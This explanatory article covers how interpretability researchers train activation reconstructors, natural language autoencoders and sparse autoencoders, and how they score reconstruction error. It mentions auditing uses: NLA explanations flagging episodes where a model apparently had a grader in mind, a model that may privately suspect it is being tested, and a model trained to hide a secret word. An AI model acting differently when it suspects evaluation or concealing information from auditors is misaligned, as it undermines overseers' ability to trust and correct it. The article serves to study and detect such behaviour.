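# Training Models to Reconstruct Neural Activations for Interpretability

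## What is an activation reconstructor and what is it for?

An activation reconstructor is a model that takes a reduced description of a neural network's internal state and tries to reproduce that state. The state is a long list of numbers, and the description is much smaller. In some methods it is a short list of active features, and in others it is a few paragraphs of English. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use reconstructors to check descriptions. They compare the reconstructed numbers with the originals and treat the size of the error as a measure of how much the description left out.

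The best-known reconstructors belong to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA is a pair of language models. One writes an English explanation of an internal state, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into numbers. Six months later, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) described NLAs as a common tool in the audits that developers run before they release a model. For example, while Anthropic was training its model Claude Opus 4.8, NLA explanations pointed researchers to episodes in which the model seemed to have a grader in mind, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Auditors who rely on these explanations need to know exactly what the reconstruction test checks.

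### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

The activations of interest here come from the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, describes how this vector changes as it passes through the model. The vector starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token. Attention blocks add information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks add the results of further processing. The model then converts the final vector into probabilities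 for the next token.

Because blocks add to the residual stream, a much later layer can read information that an early layer wrote there. *Talking Heads* found cases in two language models where layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. An activation from the middle of the network is therefore a reasonable place to look for information that the model has computed but not yet expressed in its output.

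The vector usually has several thousand entries. A model with 40 layers that processes a 1,000-token document produces 40,000 such vectors, one per layer and position. The main difficulty in interpreting them is that the entries are unlabelled, rather than that there are so many. Training determines what each entry does, and each probably does many things at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties such as "this text is in French") than its vectors have dimensions. If so, the features have to overlap, and a single number can rise for any of several unrelated reasons.

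The logit lens is the simplest of several quick ways to turn an activation into words. It sends an activation from the middle of the network straight to the model's last step, which converts it into probabilities over tokens. The result is a ranking of single tokens, which tells us little if the activation encodes something more complex, such as a half-formed plan for the end of a poem.

Whatever method produces an explanation of an activation, somebody has to decide whether the explanation is any good. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, starts from the problem that nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation of it directly. Reconstruction is an indirect way to check, and it comes from an older idea in machine learning.

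### The autoencoder and its code

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a bottleneck. Its encoder converts the input into a code, and its decoder converts the code back. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the input and the output. The code has to be restricted in some way. As Šekrst and Geld explain, a code as large as the input would let the network copy the input, whereas a smaller one forces it to find a concise description.

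The activation reconstructor is the decoder of such a system, and it decodes a description of an activation. (Some writers instead call the part that turns text into a vector the "encoder", because it encodes text.) Interpretability researchers have used two quite different codes for these descriptions.

The older one is a short list of active features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The code for one activation might be "direction 40,211 at strength 3.1, direction 877 at strength 1.4", and so on for a few dozen entries. This is far shorter than the original, but it isn't readable until someone finds out what each direction stands for. After training, a person or a language model looks at the passages where a direction is most active and writes down what they have in common. EleutherAI, a research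 group that automated the procedure, also tells the labelling model how strongly the feature activates on each activating token and gives it a list of words the feature makes more likely.

In the newer design, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is text. The encoder is an activation verbalizer (AV), a language model that receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only that explanation. A person can read the code directly, without first labeling a dictionary. Text is also less restrictive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the logit lens and SAEs both limit an interpretation to a weighted sum of items from a fixed list, and that an SAE's list can have unpredictable gaps.

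The two codes also differ in what the reconstruction error tests. An SAE's decoder uses the directions and their strengths, but not the labels. A researcher could swap the label "Korean history" for "baseball" and the rebuilt vector would be identical, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that the labels are right. The labels need a separate test, usually whether they predict which new texts will activate the feature. Šekrst and Geld stress that a label can pass this test by naming something that merely tends to accompany the real trigger. An NLA's decoder works from the words themselves, so changing the words generally changes the rebuilt vector. The main attraction of the text code is that the reconstruction error measured in training depends on the words people read.

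Training to reconstruct activations doesn't require explanations to be readable or accurate. An SAE could meet its objective equally well with directions that no human could name. Likewise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the NLA objective requires the explanation to be human-readable or to bear any semantic relation to the activation. They keep the text in English mainly by first training both models on examples of readable summaries.

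### One activation, there and back

For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print a passage about the arrest of a group of officials at the Korean royal court in 1519, during the Joseon dynasty. The passage breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos".

The researchers run the passage through the target model, the frozen model whose activations they want to explain. At the last token, they copy the residual-stream vector from one chosen layer, which is about two-thirds of the way through the network for the Claude NLAs in the paper's main evaluations. The later steps receive only this vector, not the passage.

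The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt to describe a vector, inserting the activation where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The paper includes an example explanation for the Joseon passage, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and the researchers use as training material. In it, Claude writes that the dynasty's unfinished name has to be completed next, that the story has just moved from the arrests to a cabinet meeting the following day, and that the register is formal, like a chronicle's. Claude also predicts some quoted dialogue, because earlier headings in the passage contained quotations. Claude could see the passage when writing this, but a verbalizer has to write a similar explanation from the vector alone.

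The reconstructor then reads the explanation and puts out a vector of the same length as the original. In compact form, with *h* for the original activation, *z* for the explanation and *ĥ* for the rebuilt vector:

*h* → AV → *z* → AR → *ĥ*

The last step is to compare *ĥ* with *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for a system that always predicts the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

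A detail in the explanation helps the reconstructor to the extent that the activation depends on it. If the explanation had been only "a text about history", very many activations would fit, and the reconstructor could do little better than return something like their average. Adding that the history is Korean would narrow the range, and adding that the text stops partway through the title of a chronicle would narrow it much further, because a half-finished name strongly constrains what the target model is about to produce.

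The test works because the reconstructor has no access to the original vector or the passage. Whatever it recovers about this particular activation, beyond what is true of activations in general, must therefore come from the text. If it can rebuild the vector, the text carries the vector's information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which develops a different method, also describes the round trip as a way to assess how much of the original state the language retains.

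The reconstructor is itself a language model, so it can use its own knowledge to fill in much that the explanation leaves out. Given "Annals of the Jos", for example, it can infer "Joseon" and the genre. Saying that the text carries the information therefore means only that the text is enough *for this reconstructor*. A human reading the same text might learn less from it, or something different.

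### Information is not yet truth

A text can contain false statements and still carry enough information to rebuild a vector. In a separate test on writing about Korean historical records, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer's output wrongly described a passage as referring to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not include. The wrong title still points to the right country, dynasty and kind of document, which could help a reconstructor rebuild the vector.

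Šekrst and Geld base their whole critique on this gap. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows that an explanation is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book without giving any reliable information about its plot.

This seems logically right, and the people who build NLAs don't dispute it. Anthropic's announcement says that explanations can be wrong, and that its researchers read them for recurring themes and try to confirm findings by other methods. How often the gap causes trouble in practice is an empirical question. A verbalizer's statements might be mostly true because true statements are the easiest way to convey the information, but they might not be. The reconstruction score can't settle this alone because it only compares vectors, so researchers have to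 check separately whether the sentences are true.

### Where the idea came from

Several people arrived at the text version independently. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed an architecture much like an NLA, which they called a Consistency Lens. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. He and his colleagues published the paper on May 7, 2026, with training code and trained NLAs for several open models, and they credit the 2023 proposal in their acknowledgements.

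Chalnev reached nearly the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong. He started from an idea in machine translation, that text translated into another language and back should end up roughly where it began. He treated activations as one language and English as the other, and trained a pair of models based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using the quality of the round trip as the training signal. To test them, he took a pool of 1,000 activations, generated a description of each, turned it back into a vector, and looked for the nearest original. It was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But when the text had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had someone called Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval score mostly confirms that the cycle works, and that cycle consistency "doesn't imply good descriptions".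 He argued that training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original one, including a word-for-word copy of the original prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for the text-to-vector half. HyperSteer is a language model, not paired with a verbalizer, that maps written prompts to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

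### Methods that only read activations

Many systems that describe activations in words have no reconstructor, and they are easy to confuse with NLAs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, even uses the phrase "activation verbaliser" in its heading for one of them, LatentQA.

LatentQA is the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) credits Pan and colleagues with introducing the task in 2024, along with a supervised method for training a language model to do it, and extends the approach to a much wider range of questions. The resulting models are called activation oracles. A typical training example comes from a conversation in which the target model has a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how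 the target model will behave, and learns to give the answer written by another model that could see the instruction. In other examples, the oracle answers yes/no questions about a text or gives the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

This works fairly well on some tasks. For example, researchers can give the oracle an activation from a model that has learned to hint at a secret word but never state it, and ask what the word is. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks of this general kind.

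An oracle cannot turn its answer back into a vector. Training it requires questions whose answers the researchers already know, and when it is used on an activation that nobody understands, they have no score for its answer. This matters because of the ways oracles fail. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and found many answers too vague to be falsifiable. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently hallucinated. Some apparent successes came from guessing the nearby text and paraphrasing it. NLAs have versions of these problems too, as the example of Sarah's marbles shows, but with an NLA a researcher can at least measure how much of any activation the words preserve.

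NLA explanations also don't require a question. An oracle answers only what someone thought to ask, and the wording of the question can suggest an answer. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, NLA explanations mentioned the idea of a Russian-speaking user without anyone asking about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the question that could have revealed this.

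A system can also compress activations into a narrow code without being a reconstructor. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compresses activations into a sparse list of concepts, as an autoencoder might, but trains its decoder to use the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Training therefore keeps whatever helps with the answers and can discard the rest of the vector. Adding a reconstructor to an oracle and scoring the oracle's replies by how well they allow the activation to be rebuilt would not help much. "Yes" can be the correct answer to an important question about an activation, but almost nothing of the activation could be rebuilt from it.

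## How is the error between two activation vectors measured?

Researchers can score a reconstruction with a single number by comparing it directly with the original activation vector, or by substituting it into the target model and measuring how much the model's predictions change. NLA training relies on direct comparison, while several recent papers on SAEs report both measures.

### Squared error and cosine

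To compute the squared error, subtract the rebuilt vector from the original entry by entry, square each difference and add up the squares:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = (*h*₁ − *ĥ*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *ĥ*₂)² + …

The mean squared error (MSE) is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries, averaged over many activations. Some papers also divide by the number of entries. Because the differences are squared, one entry that is off by 10 adds as much to the error as a hundred entries that are each off by 1.

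Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors, so doubling every entry of *ĥ* changes the squared error but not the cosine similarity. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

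Multiplying out the square shows how the two measures are related:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = ‖*h*‖² + ‖*ĥ*‖² − 2 *h*·*ĥ*

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and the dot product is the cosine, which leaves

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*h*, *ĥ*)

Once the lengths are fixed, any drop in the squared error raises the cosine by half as much, so papers can describe the same objective in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues minimize the squared error between activations of length 1. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, maximizes a cosine. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, rescale every vector to length √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries, and then divide the squared error by *d*, which gives the same result as using vectors of length 1. Their reward is 0 for a perfect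 reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

### Why training fixes the lengths

Raw activation vectors differ in length, and a few are extremely long. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. These values can be nearly the same regardless of the text. They occur alongside attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from other positions. The first token of a text is often an attention sink.

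Suppose that 999 activations have length 1, one has length 100, and a reconstructor misses each by 10% of its length. The ordinary activations contribute 0.01 each to the total squared error, or about 10 together, while the outlier contributes 100. Training would therefore favor reducing the error on the outlier far more than on all the others combined, even though the outlier may have little to do with the text.

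Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google that occasionally produces vectors much longer than the rest. They first used a logarithm in the verbalizer's reward to compress the largest errors. Their current method rescales every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so the logarithm no longer serves its original purpose.

Outliers also inflate reported scores. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, largely because of massive activations. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a nearly perfect score regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction holds a share *w* of the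 variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the reported error understates the error elsewhere by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*), which is 100 when *w* is 0.99.

Normalization removes most of this distortion. Delisle and Tan checked a GPT-2 dictionary released by OpenAI, which centres and normalizes each activation before encoding it. The unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction when measured on the raw activations, but only 1.03 times when measured on the normalized ones. Discarding the outliers can work just as well. Dropping the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered the same ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03 for a set of dictionaries called Qwen Scope. Dropping only the first token of each text isn't always enough. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B,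 but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Normalization discards an activation's length. Two activations that point the same way, one of length 5 and the other of length 500, become the same vector, so the score can't show whether an explanation conveyed the difference. This is probably acceptable, since most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block processes it. But the outliers do affect the model. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that produce massive activations could severely damage a language model's performance. A normalized reconstruction also needs a length before anyone can use it inside the target model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation with a reconstructed one, they gave it the length of the original.

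### Fraction of variance explained

A squared error of 0.12 means little without something to compare it with. For FVE, that is the error of always returning the mean activation, *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The denominator is the variance of the activations. A reconstructor that does worse than the mean gets a negative score.

In an example with invented numbers, all activations have length 1 and their mean has squared length 0.6, which is large because the activations tend to point in similar directions. The variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

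A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns the mean gets an FVE of 0. Its average cosine still looks decent at about 0.77, which is the length of the mean (√0.6).

A better reconstructor returns vectors of length 1 with an average squared error of 0.12. Its cosine is 1 − 0.12/2 = 0.94, and its FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.4 = 0.70, which is typical of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

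Dingeto deals with the misleading 0.77 in another way. He measures a floor, which is the average cosine between reconstructions and *mismatched* activations (ones that belong to other explanations), and rescales the cosine so that the floor becomes 0:

floor-corrected cosine = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

In the example, two randomly chosen activations have an average cosine of 0.6. If the reconstructions have the same mean as the originals, the floor is also 0.6, and the better reconstructor's score is (0.94 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.85.

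The floor of 0.6 is only for illustration. Dingeto uses a centred cosine, which subtracts the mean before comparing directions and so removes what all the activations share. The floor he measured was −0.001, so his correction changed almost nothing. Centring would also give about 0.85 in the example, if the rebuilt vectors are spread around the mean as widely as the originals.

| Measure | Always returning the mean | The better reconstructor |
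|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| FVE | 0 | 0.70 |
| Floor-corrected cosine | 0 (its own floor is 0.77) | 0.85 (floor 0.6) |

The last two measures give the better reconstructor different scores because their zero points differ. An FVE of 0 corresponds to guessing the mean, which has a squared error of 0.4, while a floor-corrected cosine of 0 corresponds to guessing a randomly chosen activation, which has a squared error of 0.8. The shortfall from a perfect score is therefore twice as large in FVE (0.30) as in the floor-corrected cosine (0.15).

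The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives an FVE of 0.752 for the openly released NLA that explains layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto tested the same NLA and reports 0.84. Converting his figure by doubling its shortfall from 1 gives about 0.68, which is lower than the model card's figure. The conversion is rough, and the texts were different. The model card's figure comes from the training mixture, half chat and half web text, while Dingeto used only web text. Still, comparing the two published numbers directly would probably put the results in the wrong order.

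### Two FVEs can differ too

Comparing two FVEs can also mislead, because the score depends on the texts as well as the reconstructor. If the texts in the example had been more alike, with a variance of 0.2, the same squared error of 0.12 would have given an FVE of 0.40. Blasi Núñez and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether an NLA still works on fine-tuned versions of its target model. They computed the mean and variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and used those values for every version.

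Papers also use different formulas. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines FVE using the variance of the reconstruction error instead of its average square. A constant offset has no variance, so a reconstructor that added the same wrong vector to every otherwise perfect reconstruction would score 1. Under the standard formula, the offset would lower the score, to 0 if its squared length equalled the variance of the activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the standard formula for evaluation, but trains on the squared error divided by each activation's own squared length, without subtracting a mean. In the worked example, that training error would be 0.12, which someone might easily mistake for an FVE of 0.88 when the FVE is 0.70.

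Returning the mean is also a very easy baseline to beat. *Beyond Token Scale* notes that predicting the activations of a neighbouring piece of text is harder than rebuilding the input itself, so a raw FVE depends on both the quality of the representation and the difficulty of the task. The paper divides each FVE by that of a reference predictor given the same inputs and targets.

Bazzani and Mossing provide a useful baseline for NLAs. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. The NLA looks much less informative when compared with this reconstructor than when compared with the mean.

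We therefore can't compare scores from different papers without converting them, which requires knowing the variance, the exact formula and the choice of texts. Even within one study, the choice of score can determine which method looks better. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction has roughly the same variance, before training an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B. Compared with a standard SAE, the error was 39.4% lower outside the dominant direction, but the total error was 2.4 times as high. To judge whether whitening helped, we would need to know which directions the model depends on, and we can't learn that by comparing vectors.

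### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers can also measure the error by its effect on the target model's predictions, using a splice-in test. They run the model on some text and record its predictions, then run it again on the same text, replacing the activations at the chosen layer with their reconstructions. If the reconstructions kept everything the later layers use, the predictions should stay the same.

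The three common ways to report the result all start from the model's output probabilities. The first two use cross-entropy, the model's usual prediction loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token.

Delisle and Tan define the splice cost as the rise in cross-entropy caused by the swap. If the cross-entropy goes from 3.0 to 3.5, the splice cost is 0.5.

*SharedSAE* instead reports the share of cross-entropy recovered, which sets the cost against the damage done by replacing the activations with their mean:

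recovered = (loss with mean − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with mean − original loss)

A score of 1 means that the loss didn't change, and 0 means that the reconstruction did no better than the mean. As with FVE, the same reconstruction scores higher when the baseline is worse. If using the mean raises the loss from 3.0 to 8.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.5 has recovered 0.9. If using the mean raises it only to 4.0, the same reconstruction has recovered 0.5.

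The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the swap. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over these tokens, where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* is its new one. It is 0 only if no probability changes.

KL divergence picks up changes that the loss misses. Suppose the model originally gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fish" 0.1, and the next word is "cat". After the reconstruction replaces the original activation, "cat" is still at 0.5, but "dog" is at 0.1 and "fish" at 0.4. The loss is the same, while the KL divergence is about 0.42 (using natural logarithms). KL divergence therefore seems like the better measure of whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions across all possible next words.

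### When the two kinds of error disagree

Squared error weights all directions equally, but an error's effect on the model's later layers depends on its direction. For a small error *e*, the model's loss changes by roughly *g*·*e*, where *g* is the gradient, a vector that gives how steeply the loss rises in each direction. To this approximation, only the part of the error along *g* affects the loss.

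A small geometric error can therefore have a large effect on the model's behaviour. For example, if the choice between "is" and "are" depends on one direction in which activations vary only slightly, a reconstruction that flips the sign of that component might lose a fraction of a percentage point of FVE but produce the wrong verb every time. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats FVE as secondary to the share of the model's performance that remains when reconstructions replace the original activations. It suggests that reconstruction errors in the activations of attention blocks may have a larger effect on behaviour.

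Large errors can also be harmless, if they fall in directions that the rest of the model doesn't use. In one of Dingeto's experiments, an activation demonstrably contained information, but intervening on it barely changed the model's behaviour. An imperfect reconstruction can even lower the prediction loss. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which trains SAEs on diffusion language models (models that fill in masked words), found that inserting the SAE did this at some layers. The reconstruction error changed the predictions in a way that happened to suit the test text. This change would still have been an error when measured by KL divergence, which can't be negative.

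It isn't clear that the functional test is the right one for auditing, because it checks only what affects the model's predictions on the texts that the researchers chose. For example, a model might represent a suspicion that it is being tested without this changing its next few words. A reconstruction that lost the suspicion would then pass the test. Its squared error would increase, but only very slightly if the suspicion took up little of the vector.

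NLA training still uses the geometric error. Bazzani and Mossing changed several other parts of the training procedure in November 2026 but kept negative mean squared error as the verbalizer's reconstruction reward. Their procedure scores eight candidate explanations for every activation, and a functional reward would require running the target model's remaining layers for each one.

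## How are activations rebuilt from a sparse numerical code, and what does the error cost?

Most of the evidence about imperfect reconstructions comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used. An SAE's decoder only multiplies and adds, so its errors are easier to trace to a cause than those of a reconstructor that is itself a language model.

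### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs at OpenAI on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their baseline is a design that Anthropic researchers used in 2023. With *h* for the activation and *f* for the list of feature strengths, the encoder and the decoder are:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

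*ĥ* = *D* *f* + *b*

Training sets the values in the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. The encoder subtracts *b* from the activation, takes the dot product with each row of *E* to get one number per feature, and adds *c*. The ReLU function then replaces every negative number with 0, which gives each feature's strength. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's column of *D*, sums the results and adds *b* back. If feature 40,211 has strength 3.1 and feature 877 has strength 1.4, the rebuilt vector is *b* + 3.1 × (column 40,211) + 1.4 × (column 877), plus the terms for any other active features.

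There are many more features than entries in the activation. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on it with up to 131,072 features. A dictionary of that size could simply copy the activation with 1,536 features, one for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the feature strengths:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

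The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of *f*. The researcher chooses λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

An SAE could cut this penalty in half without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column of *D*. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) prevents this by multiplying each strength by the length of its column before adding it to the penalty.

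### How the penalty shrinks the reconstruction

Suppose that only one feature is active, that its column has length 1, and that the strength that would reproduce the activation exactly is *a* = 2. With λ = 0.4, training minimizes

(*a* − *f*)² + 0.4*f*

The slope of this expression is −2(*a* − *f*) + 0.4, which is zero when *f* = *a* − 0.2. For *a* = 2, the best strength is therefore 1.8. Lowering the strength from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.08.

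In general the strength comes out λ/2 too low, and any feature with a true strength below λ/2 gets a strength of zero. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature that should have a strength of 0.5 ends up at 0.3, a loss of 40%, compared with 10% for the feature that should have had 2. The errors also add up. If 50 active features are at right angles to each other and each comes out 0.2 too low, the total squared error is 50 × 0.04 = 2, even though the SAE found all the right features.

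Statisticians have known since the 1990s that L1 penalties shrink the values they penalize. To measure this shrinkage in SAEs, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder, kept the set of active features fixed, and searched for the feature strengths that minimized the squared error with the same decoder. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the search raised the strengths on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. The new strengths improved both the squared error and the target model's predictions, but closed only part of the gap to a design without the penalty, so the choice of features must have been worse too.

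### TopK and JumpReLU

The penalty is meant to limit the number of active features, but it grows with how strongly they activate. The designs that replaced it limit that number directly.

A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to 0. If *k* is 2 and the outputs are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the code is 2.0, 1.1, 0 and 0. The loss is only the squared error, with no penalty that shrinks the remaining strengths. Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better strengths on TopK SAEs and found that the search no longer raised the strengths on average. TopK also gave a lower squared error than the L1 design for the same number of active features, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models, adopts TopK for the same reason.

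A TopK SAE uses exactly *k* features for every token, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would prefer to set only the average number of features per token. TopK SAEs also overfit to the value of *k* used in training. Allowing slightly more features after training lowers the squared error, but allowing many more raises it substantially. Training on two values of *k* at once prevents this but gives slightly worse results at the original *k*.

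A JumpReLU SAE lets the number of active features vary. It gives each feature a threshold θ, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, an output of 2 stays at 2 and an output of 0.3 becomes 0. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the loss for Gemma Scope, a widely used set of these SAEs from Google DeepMind, as the squared error plus λ times the number of active features.

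In the single-feature example, suppose the penalty is 0.4 per active feature. Keeping the feature at its full strength of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, while dropping it adds 2² = 4 in squared error, so training keeps it. The strength stays at 2 because reducing it to 1.8 would add error without lowering the penalty. Training would drop the feature only if its true strength were below √0.4, or about 0.63.

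Penalizing the number of active features makes training harder. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the slope of the penalty is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the threshold. JumpReLU SAEs address this with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope during training.

### Features that stop working

Features can also stop activating. A feature that is never among the *k* largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and training can't improve it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their SAEs died. They also cite an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

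Their remedy is an auxiliary loss. They use the dead features that respond most strongly to rebuild what the normal reconstruction misses, *h* − *ĥ*. Adding the error of this second reconstruction to the loss gives the dead features a gradient, which moves them towards directions that the live features miss. The researchers also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially responds to the direction it writes. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead.

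### What happens when the reconstruction goes back in

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with reconstructions from that 16-million-feature SAE. They report that the reconstructions avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero. However, the modified model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

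Both figures describe the same rise in loss. The authors prefer the compute figure because zeroing the residual stream is a very easy baseline to beat. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a fairly small rise in loss is enough to cancel out a lot of compute, and the compute figure doesn't mean that the SAE lost 90% of what GPT-4 represents. But the abilities that separate a late model from an early one are often those that interpretability researchers most want to explain, and the SAE may reconstruct these worst.

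In the 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee tested whether the size of an SAE's error accounts for the damage to the model's predictions. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original, so both had the same squared error. Putting the reconstruction into the model changed its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage didn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a random error in hundreds of dimensions falls mostly in directions the model hardly uses, while an SAE's errors lie among the directions in which real activations vary.

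*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024), found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. This would be impossible if the SAE missed only random noise. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones, which makes it doubtful that adding more features would eventually remove all the error. Gao and colleagues had seen a hint of the same problem, because their data fitted a curve in which some error remains however large the SAE becomes.

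### Training on the target model's predictions

If squared error is a poor guide to the damage, the SAE can be trained to reduce that damage directly. In end-to-end training, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced for SAEs in 2024, the target model runs its remaining layers on the reconstruction *ĥ* to produce next-token probabilities. The loss is the KL divergence between these probabilities and the original ones, together with some constraint on the number of active features. The target model stays frozen, and the gradient passes back through its layers to the SAE.

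Braun and colleagues tested two losses, one based on the output alone and another that also compares the activations in later layers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* describes their loss as KL divergence in place of reconstruction error, whereas Karvonen describes it as KL divergence combined with squared error.

Using both terms matters because different activations can produce the same output. Karvonen trained one SAE on KL divergence alone and another on both terms. They affected the target model's predictions in almost the same way, but the KL-only SAE had a much larger squared error. It preserved the predictions without accurately reconstructing the activations, which would be a serious failure for someone who wants to know what the model represented at that layer.

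End-to-end training takes much more compute than ordinary SAE training, which can store activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for several SAEs. The end-to-end version has to run the target model on whole texts at every step, once normally and once with the reconstruction, and then compute gradients through it. Karvonen estimates that this alone quadruples the compute. The total can grow much more when researchers train several SAEs at once, because the SAEs can't share stored activations.

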